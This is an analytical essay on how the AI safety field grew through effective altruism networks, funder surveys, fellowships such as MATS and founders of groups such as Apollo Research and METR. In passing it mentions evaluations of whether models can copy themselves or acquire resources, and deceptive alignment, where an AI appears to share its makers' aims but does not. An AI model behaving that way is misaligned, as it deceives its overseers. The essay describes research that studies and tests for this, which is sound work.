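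Neither started out as an AI organisation. 80,000 Hours compares problems by their importance, how much progress people can make on them, and how few people already work on them. In Overthink's *Episode 101*, a podcast interview, the social scientist Shazeda Ahmed recalled that AI safety did well on this test because its supporters thought it hugely important and open to progress, and said that everyone else was working on AI ethics. The *EA Survey 2020*, an open questionnaire for effective altruists, found a similar shift in the wider movement. Global poverty had fallen steadily in members' ratings since 2015, while AI risk and animal welfare had risen.

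In March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would put its proactive effort into helping people work on a safe transition to artificial general intelligence, which it thought AI companies might plausibly build by 2030. The version on its own site, *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), gives the timeframe as "within the next decade" instead. 80,000 Hours kept its older material on other causes online.

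*The soul of EA is in trouble*, an essay by a member of the movement, called 80,000 Hours' narrower focus perhaps the clearest sign of effective altruism's turn to AI, but conceded that AI careers had always come first to some degree. An 80,000 Hours staff member also thought the change was less of a break than it looked, but acknowledged that it could lose the organisation its traditional audience and so reduce even its effect on AI. Another participant in that discussion pointed out that 80,000 Hours had brought many people into effective altruism, whatever cause they later chose.

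### From a web search to a job

One person found 80,000 Hours before university, while searching online for careers advice. At Oxford they joined the effective altruism group and made friends who argued with them about AI safety. Someone from the group told them to apply for a summer research fellowship. They met more people in the field through a second fellowship, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and applied to Open Philanthropy when they graduated.

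Another student received a copy of *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on threats to humanity's survival, when he arrived at Harvard. He joined the seven to ten people who met weekly in a dining hall to discuss such threats, then attended a long workshop in California and a research bootcamp, interned at Redwood Research and became director of Harvard's AI safety group. Several people eventually persuaded him to join OpenAI. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker collected both stories to make the case for this kind of work, so they were selected for being successes. In both, the next step often came from somebody the student had already met.

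80,000 Hours publishes a podcast, guides and videos, advises people individually, and has restarted a headhunting service. Its job board lets readers pick a cause and see vacancies that might help with it. Ahmed noted on Overthink that the AI listings had spread from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to Microsoft and the British government. A student with no contacts in the field can learn from one website what the problem is, why it matters and who is hiring.

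The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) contributed mainly through conferences and groups. In its review of 2020, it reported funding 20 groups, with new grants for Cambridge, Harvard, Brown, Yale and MIT among others (Centre for Effective Altruism, 2020). It described fellowships, its name for courses of about eight weeks, as a good way to bring in many newcomers. Grants in New York and Cambridge paid for three full-time organisers. CEA also gave extra help to 19 university groups, which it chose mainly for their universities' record of producing highly influential graduates, such as Nobel prize winners, politicians and major philanthropists.

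The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) gave a modest estimate of the results. *CEA's 2020 annual review* credited ten grants from 2019 with 64 weak cases of impact, 19 moderate ones and 3 strong.

By 2023 many campuses had clubs devoted to AI safety alone. Students on a new Open Philanthropy fellowship led many of these clubs, according to *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023), a Washington Post report carried by the Anchorage Daily News. The clubs taught machine learning and helped members find jobs at AI start-ups and safety nonprofits. One organiser, Gabriel Mukobi, hoped to make Stanford a hub for AI safety and thought it lagged behind Berkeley.

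### What the surveys found

The first survey ran from September to November 2020. Open Philanthropy wanted to know what had helped people get into "longtermist" work, which aims to benefit the far future and is mostly on AI, pandemics and the growth of effective altruism. Rose writes in *Introduction & Takeaways*, the survey's main write-up, that the purpose was to make better grants to support such people and increase their number.

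Advisers in each field nominated people whose careers they expected to do a great deal of good. Open Philanthropy's guideline was that advisers should be willing to give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to keep a nominee in the field. It invited 242 people to fill in a questionnaire that probably took about three hours, offered each of them $200, and received 217 replies.

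Respondents first answered an open-ended question about what had most increased the good they expected to do. Each named about four things. Of the 867 answers, 45 to 50 percent had a clear link to effective altruism or neighbouring communities. The others included a supportive family and a naturally open mind.

Respondents then rated 34 organisations, writings and meeting places. Organisations received 60 to 70 percent of the credit, writings 20 to 30 percent, and groups and discussion platforms 10 to 20 percent. The open question also let people credit individuals they had met, and these took about 30 percent of the credit that Open Philanthropy could assign to a named person, organisation, text or group. Rose lists the items that did well on several measures:

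- 80,000 Hours, CEA and the Future of Humanity Institute
- local and university groups
- the writings of Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Peter Singer

The groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard accounted for 40 to 55 percent of the credit that went to groups. Open Philanthropy had thought that a few community-building efforts might be more than a hundred times as influential as the rest, but it found that influence was spread much more evenly.

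The 2023 survey covered 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. They included employees of AI companies, staff at leading safety organisations and promising newcomers. When asked for their top four influences, again without a list to choose from, 60 percent named at least one programme or organisation that Open Philanthropy's capacity-building team was funding. The shares below overlap because a person could name several items.

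| Influence named in 2023 | Respondents | Share of 329 |
|---|---|---|
| A university group | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| Open Philanthropy | 14 | 4% |
| Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| The MATS research fellowship | 6 | 2% |

### How much of the 60 percent survives?

The biggest problem is that the funder chose the respondents. Suppose that the field has 300 people and that such programmes strongly influenced 100 of them. If a survey reaches 30 percent of those 100 but only 10 percent of the other 200, it will have 30 respondents from the first group and 20 from the second. Then 60 percent of respondents credit a programme, although the true share is one third. If the first group were only twice as likely to appear, the same 60 percent result would correspond to a true share of about 43 percent.

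Nobody has measured the real ratio, but the 2020 procedure suggests a bias towards people close to Open Philanthropy's social network. Advisers nominated people they knew, and some advisers worked at organisations on the list. Among those invited, people on the fringes of the network seemed somewhat less likely to reply. The sample was also unusually privileged. *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021) reports that 44 percent of respondents had taken their first degree at one of the world's top 15 universities, compared with about 15 percent in the previous year's open survey of effective altruists. Even so, one third would be a remarkable share for programmes that depended on the same funder.

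A second weakness is that people are poor judges of what changed their lives. In the 2020 survey, Open Philanthropy ranked first or second when respondents saw its name on a list of influences, but thirteenth or fifteenth when they had to name influences themselves. Open Philanthropy could also identify respondents, many of whom worked in fields where it was a likely funder. The 2023 figure comes from the open question, which reduces the effect of prompting, but respondents still knew who was asking.

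The surveys also missed people who left. Rose acknowledges that the 2020 data mainly cover success stories and include little about people the community drove away. 80,000 Hours thinks few people give up on AI safety after one bad impression, but admits that people who never get involved are hard to survey. It also warns that the most capable people may be the easiest to put off, because they have high standards and good alternatives.

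Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, which Open Philanthropy did not run, gives some support to the main finding. It covered about ten times as many people as the funder's survey, and 37.1 percent credited 80,000 Hours' website with one of the largest effects on their ability to do good. The figures were 20.6 percent for the 80,000 Hours podcast, 25.6 percent for effective altruism groups and 38.7 percent for personal contacts. Open Philanthropy's nominations therefore cannot fully explain 80,000 Hours' high score. But this survey also drew on effective altruists, so it cannot show how people outside the movement came to work on AI safety.

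80,000 Hours has since cited the 2023 result to support capacity-building. It says the largest funder surveyed "several hundred people in the field" and over 60 percent cited a specific project. That description is too loose, because the respondents were a hand-picked group. 80,000 Hours was also one of the projects they credited.

People who sincerely credit a programme might also have entered the field without it. One Coefficient Giving staff member said they would probably have entered AI governance anyway, but that a grant and a fellowship had made them useful much sooner. 80,000 Hours tries to allow for this in its estimate for BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses on AI safety. Nearly 1,000 of BlueDot's more than 7,000 participants now work full-time in the field. 80,000 Hours estimates that if the courses made each of them about 10 percent more likely to join, BlueDot is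 responsible for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers.

The 10 percent is an assumption. The 1,000 is also odd, because 80,000 Hours puts the whole field at just over a thousand people in 2025. Either most of the field has taken a BlueDot course or the two counts use different definitions of an AI safety job.

Neither survey covered what people would have done in the field had they entered it another way, which matters more for path dependence than whether they would have joined at all. A student who came to the same concern through a computer science department might have arrived two years later, with a different supervisor, different friends and a different idea of what a safety organisation looks like.

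### An outside study

Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton began studying the AI safety community in 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund was giving it large sums. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that she had long noticed a tight cluster of its members around Berkeley and wanted to see how the money would affect the community. The team examined the fund's grant recipients and 80,000 Hours' website, among other sources, and published *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* in First Monday in 2024.

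Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, lists the four areas of community life that they analysed:

1. Web forums and career advising, which bring people in and keep them talking to one another.
2. Forecasting of when advanced AI will arrive and what it will do.
3. Research on AI safety, some of which people post on forums without peer review.
4. Prize competitions, which offer money for work on the community's questions.

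Ahmed and colleagues concluded that effective altruists, longtermists and people who study existential risk had merged into an "epistemic community" with shared values and ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. The community's recruiting and research support each other, and its members' jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations keep its ideas in public debate. A later paper, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), uses the study to warn of a monoculture that runs on trust and reputation. To counter this, it proposes a code that would require researchers to share their materials and let outsiders check their claims.

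The study convincingly explains how the parts fit together, but it deliberately excludes most discussion of neighbouring communities, such as AI ethics, so it cannot show that AI safety is more closed than they are. Most academic fields also recruit students, teach them jargon and hire people whom colleagues recommend. The study does not estimate how many people entered by each route.

Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the journal issue, went further, telling Hendrix that the recruiters had built "a funnel that pulls scientists and policy-oriented folks into a very specific ideology". Ahmed, however, said on Overthink that most of the people she had interviewed were very earnest, and that some neither identified as effective altruists nor believed in longtermism. Some told her they just liked the community, and were sometimes wearing its merchandise when they said this.

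The abstract drew little argument when someone posted it on LessWrong. One reader found it hard to read and could not identify the main point. In another discussion of the field's failings, a member agreed that the field was too insular but asked how far anyone could avoid that.

Insiders have made more specific complaints. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* warns that reading group members may skim the texts and leave believing the conclusions without understanding the arguments. This is a serious problem if the aim is to produce researchers, because someone who cannot explain the argument for a risk will struggle to notice when part of it is wrong. The piece also considers the opposite view, that people might do useful work without having worked out for themselves why AI safety matters.

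### How the loop closes

Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team gave away more than $150 million in 2025 and employed 11 people, a third of the foundation's AI grantmakers. Its largest grantees include 80,000 Hours, CEA and the MATS fellowship. People who go through these programmes then take jobs at other organisations the foundation supports, and sometimes at the foundation itself.

*The perils of AI safety's insularity* gives the example of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models and has hired former staff of Coefficient Giving, Longview and 80,000 Hours. The article appeared in Transformer, a news outlet that discloses Coefficient Giving as its main funder. Employers, like overstretched grantmakers, save time by choosing people they know. Alex Altair, who had recently been recruiting for a small research team, told Transformer that he had to vet strangers first.

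Funders then treat the success of these recruits as a reason to fund more recruiting. That is sensible if the programmes work, and a donor who doesn't want to wait has few better guides. But the funder also helps define success. In a 2020 survey, a small group of advisers gave every respondent a confidential score for the expected value of their career, which Open Philanthropy used to weight the answers. OpenAI rose sharply in the weighted results because its employees tended to have high scores and to say that their employer had increased the good they could do. The survey took place shortly before several of those employees left to found Anthropic. Someone who thought working at OpenAI did harm would have weighted the same answers quite differently.

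The timing suggests that the survey's findings, or the beliefs behind them, influenced what Open Philanthropy funded, which makes this circle more worrying. University groups did well in the survey in 2020, and by 2023 Open Philanthropy was paying students to run them. Rose describes the survey as one input among many and announces no change of policy, so this sequence doesn't establish that the survey led to the funding. It is still the kind of dated link that a claim of self-reinforcement needs.

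The loop produces some kinds of worker better than others. Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that train newcomers, estimate that about 2,000 people will complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026, compared with about 300 in other kinds of fellowship. 80,000 Hours reports that one policy institute received thousands of applications for a fellowship, but only a few qualified people applied to help run it. Most participants in a programme for student organisers have gone into research, although their experience suited them to recruiting and training others.

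Supporters of capacity-building take this as a reason to spend more on it. They argue that someone who persuades one equally able friend to spend a career on the problem has almost doubled their own effect. *Now what?*, a critique on LessWrong, calls this the "classic EA pyramid scheme argument" and points out that if everyone followed it, nobody would be left to do the research. The field is far from that point, with about seven research fellows for every fellow of another kind. The figures fit a pipeline that has kept the purpose it had in its early years, when the field lacked researchers.

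### Who else would have trained them?

Defenders of the pipeline reply that it had no established route to displace. 80,000 Hours says the field barely existed before 2017. It accepts that advanced language models later attracted people without any recruiting, but does not think the field would have grown nearly as much without deliberate recruiting. It also denies that advisers push people down a set path. In its experience, advice usually makes people think harder about their careers, and they tend to notice when it does not suit them.

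Academics' attitudes support much of this defence. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics had dismissed alignment research as "very fringe". Federal agencies had little interest in funding it. A student who wanted to work on the problem in 2015 would have had trouble finding a supervisor, let alone a course. 80,000 Hours therefore had little university training to crowd out in those years.

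Exceptions such as the Future of Humanity Institute and Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley were only partly independent of the same network, because Open Philanthropy funded them. The defence explains how one route came to dominate, but it does not show that the route had no effect. With so few other ways in, the habits of a few advisers and student groups could spread further than they would have in a crowded profession.

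The defence has also weakened over time. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, now calls AI safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science and says that academia is "not hurting for students". Universities can now train many of the people whom only the early network would once have taken on. But employers at safety nonprofits still often find it easier to hire someone they already know than a new doctoral student.

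## Which organisations grew out of which, and who made the introductions?

Founders depend on acquaintances even more than job applicants do, because they need money before they have any work to show. Open Philanthropy itself came about partly through an introduction. Moskovitz has publicly thanked Daniela Amodei for luring Karnofsky to San Francisco for his first meeting with Moskovitz and Tuna, and wrote that other advisers would probably not have mentioned AI to the couple. As a technology billionaire, Moskovitz would no doubt have heard about AI risk eventually, but later and from someone who knew different people.

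Several of the field's best-known organisations grew out of the Future of Humanity Institute, OpenAI or a circle of people around one office in Berkeley.

### From Oxford to GovAI

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is a think tank that advises governments and companies on advanced AI. According to GovAI, it began at Yale in 2016 under the political scientist Allan Dafoe, became an academic centre at Oxford in 2018 and left the university in 2021. At Oxford it was part of the Future of Humanity Institute. Open Philanthropy supported Dafoe's work at Yale in 2017 and continued to support it at Oxford, giving the university £323,646, according to Good Ventures. In its annual report for its first year at Oxford, GovAI (2018) also thanked the Future of Life Institute and the Leverhulme Trust, a British funder of ordinary academic research.

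GovAI stopped being an Oxford centre after DeepMind offered Dafoe a senior role. The university would not let him hold both posts, and GovAI's status as a centre depended on him. According to *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*, the staff had already considered independence, because a nonprofit would have much less administration and most of the group's members worked outside Oxford.

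When GovAI changed its legal form, it stayed in the same building as its parent, the Future of Humanity Institute, and CEA, which acted as its temporary legal host. By July 2022, according to the wiki entry *Centre for the Governance of AI*, it had received nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy, more than $600,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and more than $170,000 from Effective Altruism Funds. The Future of Humanity Institute has since closed, and Sandberg (2024) called his final report on it, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, an epitaph. GovAI now trains more than a hundred fellows a year, and some of its alumni have founded organisations.

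### The people who left OpenAI

Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI with several colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021. Tallinn and Moskovitz were among its first investors, joining a $124 million round that Tallinn led that May. FTX later invested $500 million. After FTX collapsed, the sale of its stake raised $884 million towards repaying its customers, Fortune (2025) reported.

Paul Christiano also left OpenAI in 2021 and set up a nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Beth Barnes, another former OpenAI employee, led a team there that tested whether AI models could do dangerous things, such as copy themselves or acquire resources. In 2023 her team became METR, an independent nonprofit. Transformer reports that several of METR's researchers also came from leading AI companies.

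These departures might have happened without any effective altruists. In 2021 very few people had worked with the largest language models, and most of them were at a handful of companies, so anyone who wanted to build or test such models would have recruited there. Anthropic's first funding round is better evidence of the network's influence, because the company had a research plan but no product, and it found early backers among people who had been donating to AI safety for years.

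### Redwood Research and the Berkeley office

Redwood Research ran machine-learning bootcamps, which it also used to find recruits. In its early years it also ran Constellation, a shared office in Berkeley that is now a separate organisation. Constellation hosts AI safety groups and individual researchers, and has run its own fellowships and workshops.

Max Nadeau, then a student at Harvard, came to Redwood through Impact Generator, a small workshop series held in the Bay Area in 2022. Tao Lin, whom he met there, offered him a teaching post at a Redwood bootcamp and gave him three weeks to learn the material. Nadeau had expected to be in the Bay Area for three days but stayed for six weeks. The teaching led to an internship at Redwood, during which he got to know Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy. She had offered him a job by the time he graduated, and he now works on technical safety grants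 at Coefficient Giving. He called attending the workshop "extremely random" and said it had greatly accelerated his career.

Through the same workshop series, Rachel Weinberg made a contact who let her help with a futurism conference. That experience inspired her to found The Curve, an AI conference that Coefficient Giving has funded. Adam Kaufman, another Harvard student, met Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, at a student retreat. Kaufman now works at Redwood and thinks he probably wouldn't have got the job without a conversation with Shlegeris in a hot tub.

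All three accounts come from *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a Coefficient Giving grantmaker's collection of success stories, so they cannot show how often a workshop changes a career. But a small event was decisive in each, and in Nadeau's case a chance invitation eventually led to a job at the main funder.

### From Icecone to Apollo Research

Ryan Kidd's path to MATS, the research fellowship, is better documented than most. While finishing a physics doctorate in Australia, he helped run the effective altruism group at the University of Queensland. He applied to the Future of Humanity Institute and the Center on Long-Term Risk, but both rejected him, and he might never have run a training programme if either had accepted him.

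He instead joined the first trial of MATS, then short for ML Alignment Theory Scholars. Students at Stanford had started it through the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. Their announcement, *ML Alignment Theory Program under Evan Hubinger*, came six weeks into the trial, in December 2021, when the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger was the only mentor. Kidd told the podcast Into AI Safety that the organisers had picked the trial's five participants from a single online course.

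That winter Kidd flew to Berkeley for Icecone, an invitation-only workshop on AI risk run by Lightcone Infrastructure, the parent organisation of LessWrong. Lightcone was only a few months old; *Lightcone Infrastructure* dates its announcement to October 2021. At the workshop Kidd met Karnofsky, Cotra, Shlegeris and many of his future colleagues. Another guest, Aric Floyd, said the organisers' spending per person was "kind of absurd", and that he took it as a sign that his involvement mattered.

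Kidd received contacts at Icecone, and he ranks the workshop third among the influences on his career, behind his university group and *The Precipice*. He had already taken up AI safety before he attended, but he has written that without the workshop he would probably have found it hard to make the connections and good impressions that MATS needed to grow. The MATS organisers invited him to join them partly because, as a participant, he had sent one of them a document on how he would improve the programme.

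By April 2022 he was an organiser. *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* (Kidd, Warlop and Oliver Z, 2022) invited applications for a second round with six named mentors, including Beth Barnes. The founders then moved on. Within about a year of MATS's first trial, one of them, Oliver Zhang, left to start the Center for AI Safety with the researcher Dan Hendrycks. Kidd has led MATS with Christian Smith since late 2022.

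The programme's funding grew eighteenfold from the first round to the third in little more than a year, much faster than its track record could have. Open Philanthropy gave $195,000 for the first round, a trial, and $1,008,127 for the second. The third, which listed 17 mentors, received $2,047,268, according to Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Machine Learning Alignment Theory Scholars*, and Open Philanthropy gave another $1,538,000 through a second host organisation.

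Kidd chose the mentors for the second round himself, mostly picking people whose writing had influenced him or who were around Lightcone's office when he was there in early 2022. He later thought this was "a very arbitrary way" to decide the future of AI safety, especially because the programme was growing and early choices of research topic could have "massive founder effects".

His remedy was a committee of experts. MATS identified the people Open Philanthropy consulted, or would consult, about grants and asked them which researchers to work with. Open Philanthropy liked the system and increased its funding. The podcast's host, Jacob Haimes, called this a possible red flag. Kidd denied that MATS chose mentors to please its funder, and said it had not consulted the foundation about these choices for at least two and a half years. For a recent round, about 30 advisers reviewed 275 mentor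 applications, and MATS rejected roughly 80 percent. The committee is surely less arbitrary than one man's reading list and office. But it brought the foundation's trusted advisers into the programme that trains the field's researchers, so the programme and the foundation are likely to share blind spots.

Someone gave Marius Hobbhahn Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015, and he later began a doctorate in machine learning to prepare for safety work. In 2022 the Long-Term Future Fund gave him a personal grant. He calls such grants "super important" because they removed his worries about money and showed that somebody was willing to back him. He paused the doctorate and joined the third round of MATS in early 2023. There he concluded that the biggest problem was deceptive alignment, in which an AI appears to share its makers' aims but does not, and that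 nobody was building tests for it.

On 29 May 2023 Apollo Research (2023) announced itself as an organisation that would build them. Hobbhahn has said that it "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS", where he had time to develop a research plan and found some of his first colleagues. His mentor Hubinger and other people in the Bay Area encouraged him. Rethink Priorities, the group that ran the survey of effective altruists, served as Apollo's legal host. According to *Announcing Apollo Research*, Apollo had eight people and a shortfall of $1.4 million for its first year. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* records an award of $1,535,480 in June, enough to cover the shortfall. Open Philanthropy later added $2,178,700.

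Hobbhahn says "definitely", which is stronger than anything Kidd says about Icecone, and he is better placed than anyone to judge. But his claim is only about Apollo, and someone else might have started testing for deception in 2023. Barnes's team at ARC was already testing models for other dangerous abilities. Apollo's founders thought it useful to have several "somewhat uncorrelated" evaluation teams, but Barnes was a listed mentor in the MATS round that Hobbhahn attended.

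An organisation can change its founding arrangement, as Apollo has. Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was leaving its host to become a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, so that it could grow by selling safety tools. Outside investors offered more money than it sought in its first funding round. The venture firm 50Y led the round, but Macroscopic Ventures, one of the five AI safety funders that had turned down the Center for AI Policy, also took part. Apollo had said in 2023 that it might make such a change, which probably made the change easier.

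### Offices, references and boards

Kidd compares the Bay Area to Los Angeles for actors. He says people who work at Constellation, at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) or at FAR Labs in Berkeley hear things that nobody publishes, sometimes because an honest opinion would look bad in public. They also meet more people. If Kidd met all 300 participants in a remote course, he says, that would make 300 connections. If those participants came to the Bay Area and each met a thousand others, that could make 300,000.

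Senior people's time is scarce, so Kidd expects the field will always have what he calls "gated access communities", some physical and some based on reputation online. Haimes, who lives in Colorado, objected that recruiters persuade people everywhere to care about the problem and then reserve most of the support for those who can move. Kidd answered that a three-month visit brings much of the benefit. Even in the summer of 2022, when money was plentiful, many people came to the Bay Area hoping for jobs and, by his account, very few got them.

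References matter even more to founders than to researchers. A researcher can publish an impressive paper, but Kidd says founders have no comparable standard path. They need a recommendation from one of the field's top researchers, who often advise its funders as well. The recommendation may bring three to six months of seed money, and the early results can then support a larger application. Kidd thinks this partly explains why so many MATS alumni have succeeded as founders.

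A reference saves a funder time, much as hiring acquaintances does for employers, because the funder already knows whether the referee's past recommendations turned out well. But a strong applicant without a known referee looks much like a weak one, and the funder seldom finds out when it has turned down a good one.

The same people also hold roles at several organisations. Ryan Kidd co-founded LISA and sits on its board, makes grants through Manifund, and advises five other organisations that support newcomers or founders, according to his MATS staff profile. MATS also gives other programmes the names of at least a hundred good mentors it has no room for. This spreads opportunities more widely, but it also carries one committee's preferences into other programmes.

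GovAI's first advisory board after it became independent had five members. Cotra worked at GovAI's main funder, Dafoe at DeepMind and Toby Ord at the Future of Humanity Institute, while Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley were both on OpenAI's board. GovAI still lists Toner and McCauley on its board, and Toner is also interim head of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the Georgetown think tank that Open Philanthropy paid to set up. A founder who impresses someone with several such roles may get a hearing at each of those institutions.

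### Conflicts of interest

Many of the field's personal ties also create conflicts of interest. Karnofsky has since married Daniela Amodei, now Anthropic's president, and joined the company. He has disclosed that she owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI, and that she has pledged 80 percent of the Anthropic shares to charity, though the pledge is not legally binding. He declines to give the amount. He says he often opens meetings by mentioning the conflict, and he does not claim that it leaves his views unaffected. Transformer reports that Christiano, whose centre gave rise to METR, is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving.

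Open Philanthropy acknowledges that many of its staff have close ties to organisations that benefit from its grants, and says the ties can supply useful knowledge. Its policy works as follows:

1. Everyone who investigates grants keeps a list of relevant relationships, including relatives, partners, close friends, past employers and mentors, and updates it at least once a year.
2. The legal team decides which of these could affect a grant.
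3. The investigator must then tell the people who approve the grant, bring in an independent reviewer or withdraw from the case, depending on how serious the conflict is.

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* keeps the same approach under the new name. The system is reasonable, and stricter than a promise to be fair. But its remedy depends partly on whether another suitable reviewer is available, and the foundation has only about 33 AI grantmakers, many of whom know the same people. The lists are also internal, so outsiders cannot check how often anyone withdraws.

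When GovAI announced its independence, a reader asked how it could study AI regulation fairly if a DeepMind employee helped to lead it, since new regulations could affect the share price of DeepMind's owner, Alphabet. GovAI replied that it had not settled its conflict-of-interest rules but expected people to step aside where they had a clear conflict. The policy it later published gives final authority to its director, Ben Garfinkel, and has Dafoe chair the advisory board. People with a strong conflict must not take part in the decision or offer opinions on it. GovAI refuses donations from for-profit companies, but its recusal rules cannot change its reliance on Open Philanthropy, which had provided most of its money.

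Transformer's sources said that people generally handle these ties in good faith, and the outlet notes that academics often marry one another. The comparison is partly fair, but a university department rarely gets most of its income from one donor whose staff share its social circle. Conflict-of-interest rules also apply only to applications that somebody has made, so they don't help a founder who never applied because she knew nobody to ask.

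### Incubators

Incubators could help such a founder by offering training, advice and introductions. Kidd has argued that they arrived in AI safety later than the field needed. He acknowledges that he has an interest, as a founder himself and an adviser to two incubators, Catalyze Impact and Halcyon Futures.

Catalyze Impact helps people start AI safety nonprofits. Because it is a nonprofit itself, Kidd does not expect it to take a share of what the founders it helps raise, as a commercial accelerator would. He says its purpose is to give them the visibility and credentials that donors look for. By the time of the podcast, Seldon Lab had completed its first cohort, while Constellation was still setting up an incubator. Some founders have used general start-up programmes instead, including the MATS alumni who built the companies Theorem and Atla through Y Combinator.

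One objection is that great founders succeed without help. Kidd replies that Y Combinator has still produced some great companies, and that Icecone helped him. A better objection, for anyone worried that the field's organisations are too alike, is that these incubators rely on its existing gatekeepers. A MATS alumnus helped to found Catalyze, and Constellation's programme will be part of an office that is one of the field's main meeting places. The incubators may well admit more outsiders, but insiders will still teach them what a good organisation looks like.

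### A group that started elsewhere

EleutherAI began without these introductions to funders. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao set it up in July 2020 as an online chat group for volunteers who wanted to reproduce GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, and give the result away. Companies lent the volunteers computing power, which they needed more than salaries. They published their models openly, so anyone could judge the work without knowing the people behind it. The group had no paid staff or legal body at first, and became a nonprofit only in 2023, with money from companies that included Stability AI and Hugging Face.

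The comparison with Apollo is imperfect because EleutherAI cared at least as much about open access to large models as about safety, and some of its founders already knew the arguments about AI risk. It also did not stay separate for long, as Gao was listed as a MATS mentor by April 2022, alongside Hubinger and Barnes.

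## What template did new organisations copy, and how did it spread?

Apollo Research started with a researcher who had a plan, a grant from Open Philanthropy and another charity as its legal host. Many AI safety organisations started in much the same way. Six choices recur in their announcements, in grant records and in the advice that founders give one another:

- a researcher as founder
- a seed grant from one of a few funders
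- a legal host
- a base in Berkeley or London
- a written theory of change, meaning an account of how the work will reduce the risk
- results posted on LessWrong or the Effective Altruism Forum

Not every organisation made all six, and founders seem to have picked them up from one another. As late as 2023, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo asked for someone to write a "standard playbook" for starting an AI safety organisation, and said he might do it himself.

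### The six parts

In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd (2025) names eight successful founders who work in research-heavy roles, including Yudkowsky, Barnes, Shlegeris and Hobbhahn. He thinks the community gives researchers more status than organisers, so its founders tend to run their organisations the way a professor runs a laboratory. Shlegeris replied with a simpler explanation, that organisations like Redwood mostly produce research, so their heads need to know a lot about it, though he admitted that the community's status pressures probably lead him to make worse decisions. Training programmes are an exception. Kidd came to MATS from a student group, and he believes the best training programmes had founders with similar experience.

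The seed grants came from few funders. Open Philanthropy paid for both the MATS trial and much of Apollo's first year. It often had to pay through a host, because a new group usually has no charitable status of its own. In March 2021 it recommended $210,000 for summer fellows at the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), from which MATS later grew. The money went to the nonprofit BERI, according to Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. MATS still had two hosts, BERI and AI Safety Support, for its fourth cohort, according to Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Support — SERI MATS 4.0*. MATS is now an independent charity with a British subsidiary. Neither MATS nor Apollo seems to have suffered from leaving its host, so the host is an easy part of the template to discard.

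Location is harder to change. The Swiss Existential Risk Initiative became Pivotal Research in 2024 and chose London for that summer's fellowship (Pivotal Research, 2024). Pivotal works from LISA, a shared London office that also houses LASR Labs, another training programme. Open Philanthropy gave LISA $1.65 million in 2025. A grant to a shared office can support several programmes at once, and it gives each a reason to stay there.

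The Existential Risk Alliance (ERA) set out a theory of change in its founding announcement, posted in December 2022. ERA wanted to make an existential catastrophe less likely, believed that a community of knowledgeable researchers was one of the key ways to do so, and therefore planned to run a summer fellowship in Cambridge. Kidd advises would-be founders to write a one-page pitch or theory of change and share it with friends, on forums and at office gatherings.

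ERA made its announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, where LASR Labs and Pivotal also recruit. Such forums now matter less as places to publish research. A guide for newcomers, *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*, ranks a LessWrong post or a preprint below any paper accepted by a machine-learning conference. LASR Labs advertises three papers at the main 2025 conference of NeurIPS, one of the most prestigious machine-learning conferences.

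### How MATS works

Many groups now run mentored research fellowships, in which a newcomer spends about three months on a project under someone who already works in the field. MATS, the most closely watched of these, has supported more than 500 researchers since late 2021.

MATS's *Autumn 2026* describes how it chooses them:

1. Applicants fill in a general form and pick one or more of seven tracks, such as empirical research, policy or biosecurity.
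2. Those who advance apply to particular "streams", each led by one or more mentors with their own research agenda. MATS compares this to applying to PhD supervisors.
3. Depending on the stream, they may also face interviews, coding assessments, writing samples or work tests, and MATS may send their referees a questionnaire.

In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) reports spending 22 hours on a MATS application, 13 of them on questions for particular streams, without getting an offer. yeedrag still recommends putting care into the general form, because most fellowships ask similar questions and polished answers can be reused. One applicant's report that the forms are so similar is small but direct evidence that the programmes are alike.

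Fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week. Most also meet weekly with a research manager, a MATS staff member who helps them plan the project and get past obstacles. Streams differ in how they assign projects. Mentors from Anthropic pitch theirs at the start, fellows try some out for about a week, and the final pairings are based on the fellows' preferences.

MATS pays fellows $5,000 a month and covers their housing and meals. The autumn 2026 round lasted ten weeks, and the next will last twelve, according to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*. Fellows can then apply for a further six to twelve months at $7,680 a month, and MATS accepts roughly 80 percent of those who do. It says about 80 percent of its alumni now work in AI safety or security, and around 10 percent have helped found an organisation or research team.

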